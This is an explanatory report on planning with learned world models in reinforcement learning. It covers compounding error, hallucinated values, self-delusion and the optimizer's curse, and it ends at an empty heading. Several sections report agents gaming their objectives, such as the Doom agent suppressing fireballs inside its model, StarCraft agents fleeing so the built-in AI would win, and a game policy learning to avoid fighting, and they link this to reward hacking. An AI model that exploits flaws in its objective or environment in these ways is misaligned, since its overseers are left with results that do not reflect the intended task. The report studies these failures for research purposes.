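# Planning in a Learned World Model: How Agents Come to Believe Their Own Predictions, and How Often They Should Check

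## What it means to plan in a learned model

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by considering their likely results before taking any of them. An agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that operates a computer) needs a way to predict those results. Sometimes programmers can supply one, as when they give a chess program the rules of chess. More often, nobody can write the rules down, and the agent has to learn them from records of what happened when it or somebody else acted. Researchers call the learned predictor a world model.

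An agent that plans with such a model acts on predictions, some of which will be wrong. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, Sutton (1991) described learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect" and proposed planning with them anyway.

### A robot and a door

A robot in a corridor must get through a door into the next room. The state is everything about the world that matters to this task, namely where the robot is and whether the door is open, shut or locked. An observation is what the robot's sensors detect, which is usually less than the full state. A camera, for example, can show that the door is shut but not whether it is locked. At each step the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning the handle. The state then changes, and the robot receives a reward, a number that scores the step. In this example, the designer sets the reward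 to 1 for passing through the doorway, which ends the task, and 0 for everything else. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation.

The robot gets a reward only at the doorway, so it needs another number, called value, to judge the steps that lead there. Value is the total future reward the agent expects from a state or an action, with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the value of a state is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, standing before the open door is worth 1. Standing before a shut but unlocked door, one turn of the handle earlier, is worth 0.9, and a step further back is worth 0.81. Rewards still count up to roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, a distance called the effective horizon, which is ten in this example.

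The robot could learn that a shut door is worth 0.9 by trying the door many times and averaging the discounted rewards that followed. Or, after a single turn of the handle, it could move its estimate for "shut" towards the reward it just received plus γ times its current estimate for "open", which is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. It is fast because the robot does not have to wait for the attempt to end, but the new estimate can be no better than the one it is based on.

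Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *World Models* that many authors now apply the term to general-purpose simulators, while work on reinforcement learning (learning to act from reward) uses it more narrowly. In the narrower sense, a world model consists of two learned functions. One gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the reward. Given "before the shut door" and "turn the handle", the robot's model might return a 95% chance of "door open" and a reward of 0. If the sensors do not reveal the whole state, the model must first infer it from the history of observations and actions.

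One prediction is rarely enough for planning. To look further ahead, the agent feeds the predicted state and a next action back into the model, then repeats the process. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, and its length in steps is the rollout horizon. After the first step, the model predicts from its own output rather than from the robot's sensor data.

### Three ways to use the model

The first reason to plan in a learned model is that real experience is slow and risky to collect. DQN, a program that learned to play video games by trial and error, needed 200 million samples (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*). A robot that tried one action a second would need more than six years to collect as many, and would probably damage things along the way. Letting a half-trained agent act in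 the physical world is also often unsafe (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). In a model, an agent can try anything, and Zidan and colleagues list rare and irreversible outcomes among the things it can explore there without harm. This helps only where the model predicts those outcomes correctly, and rare events are the ones for which it has the least data.

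One scheme uses the model to manufacture extra training data. In Sutton's Dyna, the agent keeps a table or network Q(s, a) with the estimated value of taking action a in state s. After each real step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there and α sets the size of the correction. It then trains the model on the same transition. Next comes the planning: some number of times over, the agent picks a state it has visited before, picks an action, takes the next state and reward from the model, and applies the same update as if the step had really happened. One real turn of the handle can in this way support a great many updates.

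*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, from 1996, gives an idea of what the robot would gain. In a maze task, Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience to reach an optimal policy, while Q-learning, which makes the same kind of update from real steps alone, needed 531,000. Dyna used more computation, making about 3.1 million updates against Q-learning's 531,000. However, the maze was deterministic, and in a small deterministic world a table that stores each observed transition is a perfect model of everything the agent has tried. The figures therefore measure the benefit of planning with a correct model and do not show what happens with a faulty one.

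A more radical scheme trains the policy entirely on imagined experience. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, which compress each camera image into a latent state, a compact list of numbers, and predict how that state will change. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes the two modes in which the model of DreamerV3, the 2023 version, runs. The model either corrects the latent state with each new observation or predicts onward without observations. The policy trains on the uncorrected rollouts from the second mode. The robot's policy would start from a remembered view of the corridor, act in the model for a while, and change according to the rewards the model predicts.

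Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 shows how far this can go. They trained a world model on recorded video of people playing the game Minecraft, then trained a policy to imitate the recorded players, and finally improved that policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without ever interacting with it during training, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. (A first success is some way from a reliable one.) The target towards which the agent adjusts its value estimates in that last stage is

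Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁],

where vₜ is the agent's own value estimate, cₜ is 0 if the task has ended and 1 otherwise, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout. At the last imagined step the target is simply v, the estimate itself, which has to stand in for all the reward that would come later. With their γ of 0.997, the effective horizon is about 333 steps. The rewards are predictions too, since a learned part of the network supplies them. Apart from the recorded moment at which each rollout begins, then, nothing in this stage of the training comes from the game.

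This recipe works only if the model is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024, since revised) credits the result to a more expressive model and some 2,500 hours of varied recordings, which together made the predictions accurate enough to train on alone. Earlier Dreamer agents kept collecting real experience as they learned. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) found diamonds without any human recordings, but took up to 100 million steps in the real game. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites DayDreamer, which learned online on a physical robot. An agent that keeps collecting experience may discover its model's errors during training, whereas one trained only on fixed recordings won't encounter them until it is deployed.

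Model predictive control, the remaining scheme, simulates outcomes at the moment of decision and can work without a trained policy. *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides each decision into three stages: simulate a set of action sequences from the current state, score each by its predicted outcome, and select the first action of the best sequence. At the door, the robot might simulate five hundred sequences of ten actions, find that the best one begins with turning the handle, and turn it. It then discards the other nine actions and searches again from what it now sees.

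In this report, re-anchoring means replacing a predicted state with an observed one before continuing, and the replanning interval is the number of actions carried out between one observation and the next. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that agents often replan at every step, which makes the control closed-loop because each action follows a new observation. A robot that carried out all ten actions without looking would be acting open-loop. Frequent replanning requires computation at every decision, whereas a trained policy answers almost at once. But according to Zidan and colleagues, the search can recover from errors by evaluating the alternatives again. A new observation corrects the robot's estimate of where it is, but if the model has the wrong rule for how handles work, the next search will use it too unless the model also learns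 from what happened.

### Agents that predict in text

A language-model agent is a language model (a network trained to continue text) connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a robot's controls. Most such agents have no separate world model, so the same network chooses each action and predicts its result. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, argue that when such an agent plans several steps ahead, it relies on its expectations of how each action will change its surroundings, and that these expectations amount to an implicit world model inside the language model.

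These agents differ in that their predictions stay in the same text as their observations. A language model works from its context, the text it has available when it produces the next piece. If one controlled the robot, its context might hold an instruction to reach the next room, a camera report that the door is shut, the agent's prediction that it will turn the handle and the door will then be open, and the command to turn the handle. If the controller reports that the handle did not move, the context also contains evidence against the prediction, but if the controller reports nothing, the prediction is all there is. A program running model predictive control discards its rollouts once it has chosen an action, whereas the language model's prediction remains in the context, a few lines below the camera report. Software can label which lines came from a sensor or tool, but the labels are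 easily lost when the agent condenses a long history into notes.

Some designers are again separating prediction from the policy. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) presents DWELL, which adds two small trainable modules to one fixed model of images and text. One module learns to predict the results of actions, and the other learns the policy. Newly collected real experience corrects the predictions throughout training.

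### Four faults

The same door can defeat the robot in four different ways:

- Its predictions drift: the model misplaces the robot by two centimetres at each step of a ten-step rollout, and the plan that clears the doorway in imagination drives the real robot into the frame (compounding error).
- Its planner picks a plan that works only in the model: the model wrongly predicts that a locked door gives way to a fast enough push, so the search prefers ramming the door to fetching the key (model exploitation).
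- It learns values from states that do not exist: the model sometimes predicts a robot halfway through a shut door, and the robot's estimates for real positions in the corridor come to depend on what that impossible position is supposedly worth (a hallucinated state).
- It records "the door is open" because it issued the command to open it (self-delusion).

Of these, drift is the least persistent. Errors compound within a rollout because each prediction starts from the last, but they don't carry over if the agent discards the rollout and observes the environment again.

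An agent that exploits a fault in its model may end up correcting the fault or relying on it more. If the robot rams the door, the door holds, and the model learns from the collision, the fault tends to correct itself, though the collision leaves a dent. Training on fixed recordings provides no such collisions, so each round of improvement can push the policy further towards whatever the model overrates. Hafner and colleagues limit this drift by keeping their policy close to a frozen copy that imitates the recorded players.

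False values persist and spread. Suppose the network assigns a value of 5 to the position halfway through the shut door, although nothing in this task can be worth more than 1. The robot will never stand there, so no real reward will correct the value. Bootstrapping then gives pushing at the shut door a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step before it a target of 4.05. Aminmansour and colleagues' Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that moving the values of real states towards those of simulated ones can mislead the policy in this way. Real pushes at the door lower the estimate for pushing, but a Dyna agent may make dozens of imagined updates for each real one, and any that passes through the impossible position raises the estimate again.

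Self-delusion reinforces itself most directly, because the agent bases its next predictions on the false record. In Song and Cai's example, an agent that has not checked whether a door is open tries to enter the next room, fails, and may keep relying on the prediction that caused the failure. It could also record that it has entered and start planning a route around furniture it cannot see. The agent derives each new entry from earlier ones, so the entries agree, and a longer record looks better supported but contains no more evidence. One look would show whether the door is open, but an agent that has already recorded it as open has little reason to check.

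## Why a planner favours its model's mistakes

A planner compares the predicted results of many plans and keeps the best. A plan can come out best because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the planner can't tell which from the predictions alone. With thousands of candidates, the model is bound to overrate some, so the search favours plans with errors that make them look good as well as plans that are good.

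### The best-looking of many plans

Suppose that every plan is truly worth 0, and that the model's estimate of each carries an independent error from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any plan named in advance, the estimate is right on average. The planner, however, names its plan after seeing the estimates. According to a table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 10 such estimates averages 1.54 and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

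(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴,

where n is the number of plans. It puts the best of 10,000 at about 3.9. A robot that compares five hundred action sequences before it touches a door handle would expect about 3.0 from its favourite. All of these plans are worth 0, so the entire promise is error.

Searching 10,000 plans instead of 100 takes a hundred times the computation and increases the gap between the chosen plan's predicted and actual results by only about 1.4. But more search never narrows the gap, and continues to widen it.

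Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank projects by estimated value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither bell curves nor independent errors. Let V be a plan's estimate and v its true value, and let c be the plan the planner chooses and b the plan that is truly best. V(c) is at least V(b), because the planner chose the highest estimate, and v(c) is at most v(b), because b is the best. Subtracting gives

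V(c) − v(c) ≥ V(b) − v(b).

The estimates don't affect which plan is truly best, so if they are unbiased, the right-hand side averages 0. The left-hand side, which is the planner's disappointment, therefore averages 0 or more.

So far, the chosen plan does worse than predicted, but the planner loses nothing by choosing it because no other plan would have done better. If one plan is instead worth 1 and the rest 0, with the same errors as before, the planner picks the good plan about a third of the time against nine worthless rivals and about one time in twelve against ninety-nine. The model is still useful, because choosing at random would succeed one time in ten and one time in a hundred. A longer list may also contain better plans, but each worthless plan on it is another chance for an error to make a worthless plan look better than the good one.

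These figures show the direction of the effect and are not a forecast for any particular agent. Errors in a world model are rarely independent, because two plans that both start by turning the same handle share any error the model makes about the handle. Ben-Haim reproduces a small example in which two plans are equally good and each is overestimated or underestimated by the same amount. With independent errors, the plan with the higher estimate is overestimated 75% of the time. If both plans share one error, the chosen plan is overestimated only half the time, and the average overestimate falls to zero. Large true differences between plans also shrink the effect. However, a learned model can be badly wrong in a place where it had little data, and a policy that improves by small steps towards higher predicted reward does not sample plans at random, so it can move straight towards that place.

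Smith and Winkler recommend distrusting the estimates and averaging each one with what the analyst expected beforehand. Ben-Haim responds by asking where those prior probabilities should come from. The designer of a planner has the same problem, and the uncertainty penalties and model ensembles covered in "Detecting when the model is guessing, and limiting the damage" are attempts to solve it.

### The fireballs that never formed

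In the classic case, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average score above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The controller that chose the moves had just 1,088 adjustable weights. They tuned those weights for survival inside the model with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the controllers that score best.

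In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting a single fireball during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because their controller could read the prediction network's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They also expect such policies to fail in the real game, because the policies lead to states that are unlike the training data and that the model gets wrong.

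Their remedy was to make the model noisier. The network predicts a probability distribution with several distinct possibilities in it, for instance that a monster fires or that it stays put. A setting called temperature controls how freely the samples depart from the likeliest possibility. At a high temperature, fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no reason, so a trick that relies on one exact response from the model stops paying off. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then played 100 real games with each:

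| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, a random policy scored 210 in the real game and the leader of the public ranking scored 820. At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the agent was almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than random in the real game. This is a weak example of exploitation, because the monsters in the model failed to shoot whatever the agent did, which left hardly anything to exploit or learn. The extinguished fireballs are a better example, because survival there depended on the agent's own movements.

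As the temperature rises, the score in the model falls at every step in the table, while the real score climbs to a peak at 1.15 and then drops. The model's scores don't show that peak, so finding it required real games. The noise made the model's false physics harder to exploit but did not correct it.

### Two policies in the wrong order

Eight years later Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, gave the fault an exact definition. Write J_T(π) for the value of policy π when T determines how states follow one another. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with

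J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Let T be the real environment and T′ the learned model. Two policies can rank in opposite orders under T and T′. For example, fetching the key to a locked door might work better than ramming the door under T but worse under T′.

The definition depends only on how a model ranks policies, so a model that halved the value of every policy would lead to the right decisions despite its poor predictions. A model with a very small prediction error can still rank two policies in the wrong order, and the usual measures of a world model, such as its average prediction error, do not detect this.

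A pair of models is exempt if one of them is trivial or if the two are equivalent. A trivial model gives every policy the same value, as the Doom model nearly did at its lowest temperature. Equivalent models rank all the policies alike. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every other pair is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset. A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A set contains an open subset if it includes at least one policy together with all the policies within some small distance of it.

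### The gradient picture

Two adjustable probabilities are enough to show the idea behind the proof. Let a be the probability that the robot fetches the key when the door is locked, and b the probability that it slows down before the doorway. In reality, raising either by 0.01 adds 0.001 to the policy's value. The model predicts the correct gain for fetching the key but three times the correct gain for slowing down. Suppose a new policy lowers a by 0.02 and raises b by 0.01. The true value changes by −0.002 + 0.001 = −0.001, and the predicted value by −0.002 + 0.003 = +0.001. The model therefore ranks the new policy higher, although it is actually worse. This happens even though the model correctly predicts that both habits help, because it gets their relative value wrong.

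The gradient of a value function at a policy is the direction of change that raises value fastest. Here it is proportional to (1, 1) in reality and (1, 3) in the model. Whenever two gradients point in different directions, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. In the proof, one short step forwards in that direction and one backwards give the two policies that form the inverted pair.

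A pair of models could be an exception to the theorem only if their gradients pointed the same way throughout the open subset. The longer part of the proof shows that such models must be equivalent. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so gradients that line up throughout a small region line up everywhere. If the first model gives two policies the same value, a path of policies connects them along which that value stays constant. Because the gradients are parallel, the second model's value stays constant along the path too. The second value therefore depends only on the first and rises whenever the first does, so the models rank all policies alike, which is the case the theorem excluded at the start.

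Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies does not remove the inverted pairs. A policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities, so the policies within some margin ε of the best include a small region where those probabilities can vary in every direction, which is all the theorem requires. The same is true of near-deterministic policies. If one action in each state must have a probability of at least 0.99, a policy that gives it 0.995 can still shift a little either way.

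If two policies are both within ε of the best in reality, choosing the worse one loses at most ε. But an agent that plans in a model can only tell which policies are near-optimal in the model, and some of those may be terrible in reality.

The theorem does not cover fully deterministic policies, because they form a finite set. In some finite sets, no model can invert the ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a task with three policies whose order is the same under every possible transition model. Other finite sets do allow an inversion, as the two policies of ramming the door and fetching the key show. Their paper leaves open what conditions on a task and a finite set of policies would allow two models to produce different rankings that do not contradict each other.

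### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an inverted pair exists, but not that a planner will end up with the worse policy of the two. In the example with the key and the doorway, a planner free to raise both probabilities would correctly do so. The model's error does harm only when the robot has to give up some of one probability to raise the other, perhaps because time is short. Selection pushes a planner towards pairs where the error does harm, and the evidence for this comes from arithmetic and experiments.

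Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions, but a robot's position and the force of its push vary continuously. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, which a camera pointed at a locked door does not provide. And because the definition is binary, it treats an inversion worth a millionth of a point the same as a disastrous one.

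Inversions can vary a good deal in size. In two three-state examples where no policy can be worth more than 10, the largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35. The false models in those examples came from a computer search through random models, and each moved more than 60% of the probability to the wrong next states for at least one action, so these sizes are weak evidence about carefully trained models. A relaxed definition that ignores inversions smaller than a chosen tolerance leads to a guarantee for short enough horizons, as "Choosing how far ahead to imagine" explains.

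### How it differs from reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent scores well on the reward its designer wrote down while failing at what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2022, in which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The definition of model exploitation has the same form. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking, but the reverse does not hold.

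The conversion counts how often the better policy π and the policy π′, which the model wrongly ranks higher, take each action in each state of the real environment, with later visits discounted. It then defines a new reward for each state and action, equal to the count for π′ minus the count for π. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences, which is always positive. For the robot, the new reward would be positive for time spent pressed against the locked door and negative for time spent carrying the key, so ramming the door would score higher in the real corridor. A robot misled by its model thus ranks the two policies as a robot with an accurate model and an absurd reward would. This construction can explain a failure after the fact but cannot detect one, because it requires already knowing which two policies the model ranks in the wrong order and their real visit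 counts.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward function gives 1 whenever the agent takes action A, and another gives 1 whenever it takes action B, regardless of the state. Always choosing A is best under the first and gets 0 under the second, so the rewards are hackable. But what happens after each action doesn't affect either total, so every transition model gives the same ranking of policies under a given reward, and a policy has nothing to exploit.

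*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, sorts such cases by whether the agent exploited a flaw in its objective or in its environment. The Doom agent is in the second group, because survival was a good objective and the false physics was the problem. However, the category can depend on which of the two the designer repairs. In a StarCraft II experiment, agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's competent built-in AI then took over and won for them. The researchers repaired the environment. If they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the case as reward hacking.

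A correct reward does not protect a planner from a wrong model, and rewarding imagined success can make the problem worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three because it passes through a wall. A person asked which route does better at the task may well choose the shorter one and so reinforce the error. The same person would probably reject the shorter one if asked which route is more realistic.

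### Promised and real results

When an agent exploits its model's mistakes, the return (total reward) that the model predicts keeps rising while the real return stalls or falls. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this in robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The policies practised inside a learned model that generates video of the outcome, and the researchers measured their success separately in a conventional physics simulator, which stood in for reality. Success in the generated videos could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind. In one illustration, the model shows a successful grasp where the actual robot fails.

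The curves came closer together after Jiang and colleagues retrained the model on recordings of the improved policy. To separate the effect of these recordings from that of having more data, they compared two models trained on 2,500 recordings each. Averaged over two sets of tasks, the finished policy succeeded 77.5% of the time when all the recordings came from the original policy, and 82.5% when 1,000 of them came from the improved policy. This fits the explanation that a policy under training moves into situations its model has not seen.

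*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) reports a steeper fall. Kieto trained a policy to play a battle game between two teams of five heroes, using imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and tested it in the real game after every update. In two training runs, real wins rose to about 30 out of 60, then dropped to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and a lower learning rate did not delay it. Inside the model, training still appeared to progress steadily. Over one such collapse, the correlation between imagined reward and real wins was only 0.23, and no other quantity that Kieto measured inside the model tracked the wins much better. Kills and deaths in the real games tracked them closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to stop fighting, because the model gave too much reward for gaining experience in safety and the reward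 penalised death.

The same model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers in the kind of games it was trained on. In 100 real games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as were actually destroyed. Some of that excess may just reflect an unfamiliar style of play, since the final policy had done much of its training in later versions of the model. Either way, a test on held-back recordings from the original collection would have missed the excess.

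Kieto's project also shows how close model exploitation and reward hacking can be in practice. The model predicted too much experience, and Kieto compensated for this error by halving the reward for experience, which was one of the most effective changes. Together with some other adjustments to the reward, this raised the agent's win rate in real games on one side of the map from 5.7% to 33.7%.

A model can overpredict success even before any policy has trained against it. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and simulated outcomes for four fixed robot policies on three two-armed tasks. The baseline model tended to show failed grasps as successful, and the line fitted to its predictions gives a predicted success rate of 8.7% for a policy that never succeeds. An improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and ranked the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty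 almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.937. This measure is relevant because exploitation is defined in similar terms. But the policies were fixed, so the result doesn't show how well the model would rank policies trained against it, which search for its weak points.

Exploitation does not always appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for an agent that learned to swing up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the agent looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. This is one simple task, and the paper cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

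Comparing predicted with real returns, a procedure described in "Testing an agent before relying on it", can also miss some of the model's errors. A model can rank two policies in the wrong order by overestimating the worse one or underestimating the better one. If it underestimates the better one, the agent carries out the worse policy, receives the return it expected, and never tries the policy that would have revealed the error.

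## When an agent's own actions and predictions count as evidence

Hallucinated states and self-delusion do lasting damage because an agent that learns from states it imagined or actions it chose can produce false evidence for its own mistakes. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent imagines steps and how often it takes real ones.

### A value with nothing behind it

Take a real state with a true value of 1 and, to keep things simple, one available action. The model wrongly predicts that this action leads to an unreachable state, and the agent's network happens to value that state at 10. With a reward of 0 and γ = 0.9, every imagined update moves the estimate towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while every real one moves it towards 1. An agent that makes ten imagined updates for each real one ends up near the average of the eleven targets:

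(10 × 9 + 1) / 11 ≈ 8.3.

With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls to about 7.8 after each real update and climbs back to about 8.6 before the next.

Using fewer imagined updates lowers the estimate, but even one per real update leaves it at 5. The estimate is also lower when the model errs less often. If only one imagined step in twenty goes to the unreachable state and the others give the correct target of 1, the estimate settles near 1.36, which is still high enough for the agent to prefer this state to one truly worth 1.3.

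Even real experience can spread the error, because a real step from a neighbouring state into this one moves the neighbour's value towards 0.9 × 8.3 ≈ 7.4.

Aminmansour and colleagues describe the values of unreachable states as essentially arbitrary, because they depend on the network's starting weights and how it generalises from other states. The values of states the agent could reach but rarely does can be just as arbitrary.

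BorderWorld is a test of the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis. It is a 42 × 42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent cannot enter. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The agent's model was correct except that it predicted the agent could step into the border and move between border cells. All value estimates started at 1, so the agent initially valued a border cell as highly as the last step to the goal.

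Aminmansour and colleagues compared five planning methods, running each 30 times for 250,000 steps. Three of the methods move the values of real states towards those of simulated states. Agents using these three improved a little and then levelled off. After 100,000 steps, they gave high values to cells beside the border and walked towards it instead of the goal in the centre, where the only reward was. Agents using the other two methods, which never make such updates, collected far more reward.

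The researchers planted the error and chose the misleading starting values in BorderWorld, so its results show that the mechanism works but not how often it occurs. To find out, they used three standard tasks (Catcher, Puddleworld and Cartpole) and models learned from 100,000 recorded steps, with no planted errors. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the same three methods did worse than Q-learning, which does no planning, so the imagined updates hurt performance overall. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, two of the three beat Q-learning. These results support the hypothesis less directly, because they show which methods failed but not which values caused the failures.

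### Simulating backwards

Both methods that succeeded in BorderWorld simulate backwards. Their model takes a state and an action and predicts an earlier state from which that action would have led there. The agent starts from a state s that it has observed, generates an earlier state ŝ, and moves the value of ŝ towards the predicted reward plus γ times the value of s. The update thus uses the value of a real state to change the value of an imagined one. If ŝ is halfway through a door, the agent has put a wrong value on a place where it will never be.

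In a table, that mistake stays where it is, but changing the value of one state in a network shifts the values of others, so the mistake can also affect the values of real states. Aminmansour and colleagues argue that the shift should be small, because the target comes from a real state and should roughly agree with what the network has already learned.

Going further back can bring the original fault in again. From a cell beside the border, one step back may land in the border and the next may land in a real cell. An ordinary update would then pull that real cell towards the border cell. The remedy is to add up the predicted rewards along the whole chain and bootstrap only at its observed end. Two steps back, the target is

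r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ² max Q(s, a′),

where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the predicted rewards and s is the observed state. However long the chain grows, the only value in the target belongs to a real state.

With models learned in advance, this multi-step method did best in all three standard tasks. The other backward method is just as safe from hallucinated values because it stops after one step, but it did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that it passed reward information back too slowly for a navigation task. Some of the multi-step method's advantage may therefore come from passing that information back faster rather than from avoiding hallucinated values.

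When several states can lead to the same one, a backward model tends to predict whichever of them the agent used to visit most, so the correct prediction changes as the policy changes. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by collecting the training data under a fixed policy. A backward model also cannot predict what will happen if a robot turns a handle, so an agent that searches when it makes a decision still needs a forward model.

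### The same fault in a perfect model

A state can spread a false value even if it is possible in the real environment. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that train on fixed recordings plus short rollouts from recorded states. They replaced the learned model with the true rules of the environment, which ought to have helped. On one set of recordings of a simulated walking robot, the score of a leading method fell from 87.7 to 7.2, where 100 is roughly expert level. For a hopping robot it fell from 106.6 to 17.2, but for a running robot it hardly changed.

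The cause is where the rollouts stop. If every rollout has ten steps, some states may be reachable at the tenth step but never earlier. The agent uses the value of each such state to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the value itself, because it never tries an action there. That value stays arbitrary, and a policy that seeks high values moves towards the state.

Sims and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a simple two-dimensional world with true dynamics, where values grew without limit. Supplying the correct values for 0.4% of the states the agent sampled fixed it. On the walking robot, the rewards inside the rollouts stayed below 10, but the agent's learned values would have required rewards of around 10⁸, so exploiting a faulty reward prediction could not have caused them.

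The leading methods had worked with learned models because they penalise uncertain predictions, and uncertainty tends to be high at the same distant states. With a perfect model, the penalty drops to zero and no longer protects the agent. Sims and colleagues instead made the value estimates cautious by training several value networks and using the lowest estimate, and the walking robot then scored 101.2 under the true dynamics. A more accurate model therefore does not prevent false values if the agent calculates them from states whose own values it never updates. Shorter rollouts, which are often used to limit compounding error, can create more such states, a drawback that matters in "Choosing how far ahead to imagine".

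### The prize and the frog

Self-delusion can arise without any rollouts or value estimates. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. The network correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

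The network then has to play with no information about where the prize is, so it copies the expert's habits and picks a box at random, say box 1. In every record where somebody opened box 1, the prize was inside, so the network predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the correct probability is one half. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one.

The network processes its own action as if it had observed somebody else perform it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Finding the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, and so about the chance of rain, but switching it on yourself is not. In statistics, conditioning on an action means asking what is true in the cases where it happened. Intervening, written do(a), means setting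 the action from outside, which cuts its link to whatever normally causes it.

Let θ be the box that holds the prize, a the box the player opens and o what is inside. The probability of θ is then

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a),

where the sums run over both possible positions θ′ of the prize. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have opened this box with the prize at θ. That factor is evidence when the expert chooses and means nothing when the network does.

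Before the box is open, the terms with o drop out. Conditioning on the choice of box 1 gives a probability of (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1 that the prize is in that box, while intervening leaves the probability at ½. If the box then turns out to contain the frog, intervening correctly gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives 0/0, because nobody opens box 1 and finds a frog in any of the expert's games.

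The right formula depends on what causes what. If someone placed the prize after the choice, always in the chosen box, certainty would be justified, and the records would look the same. The network therefore cannot learn from the records alone which formula to use.

### Failures that raise confidence

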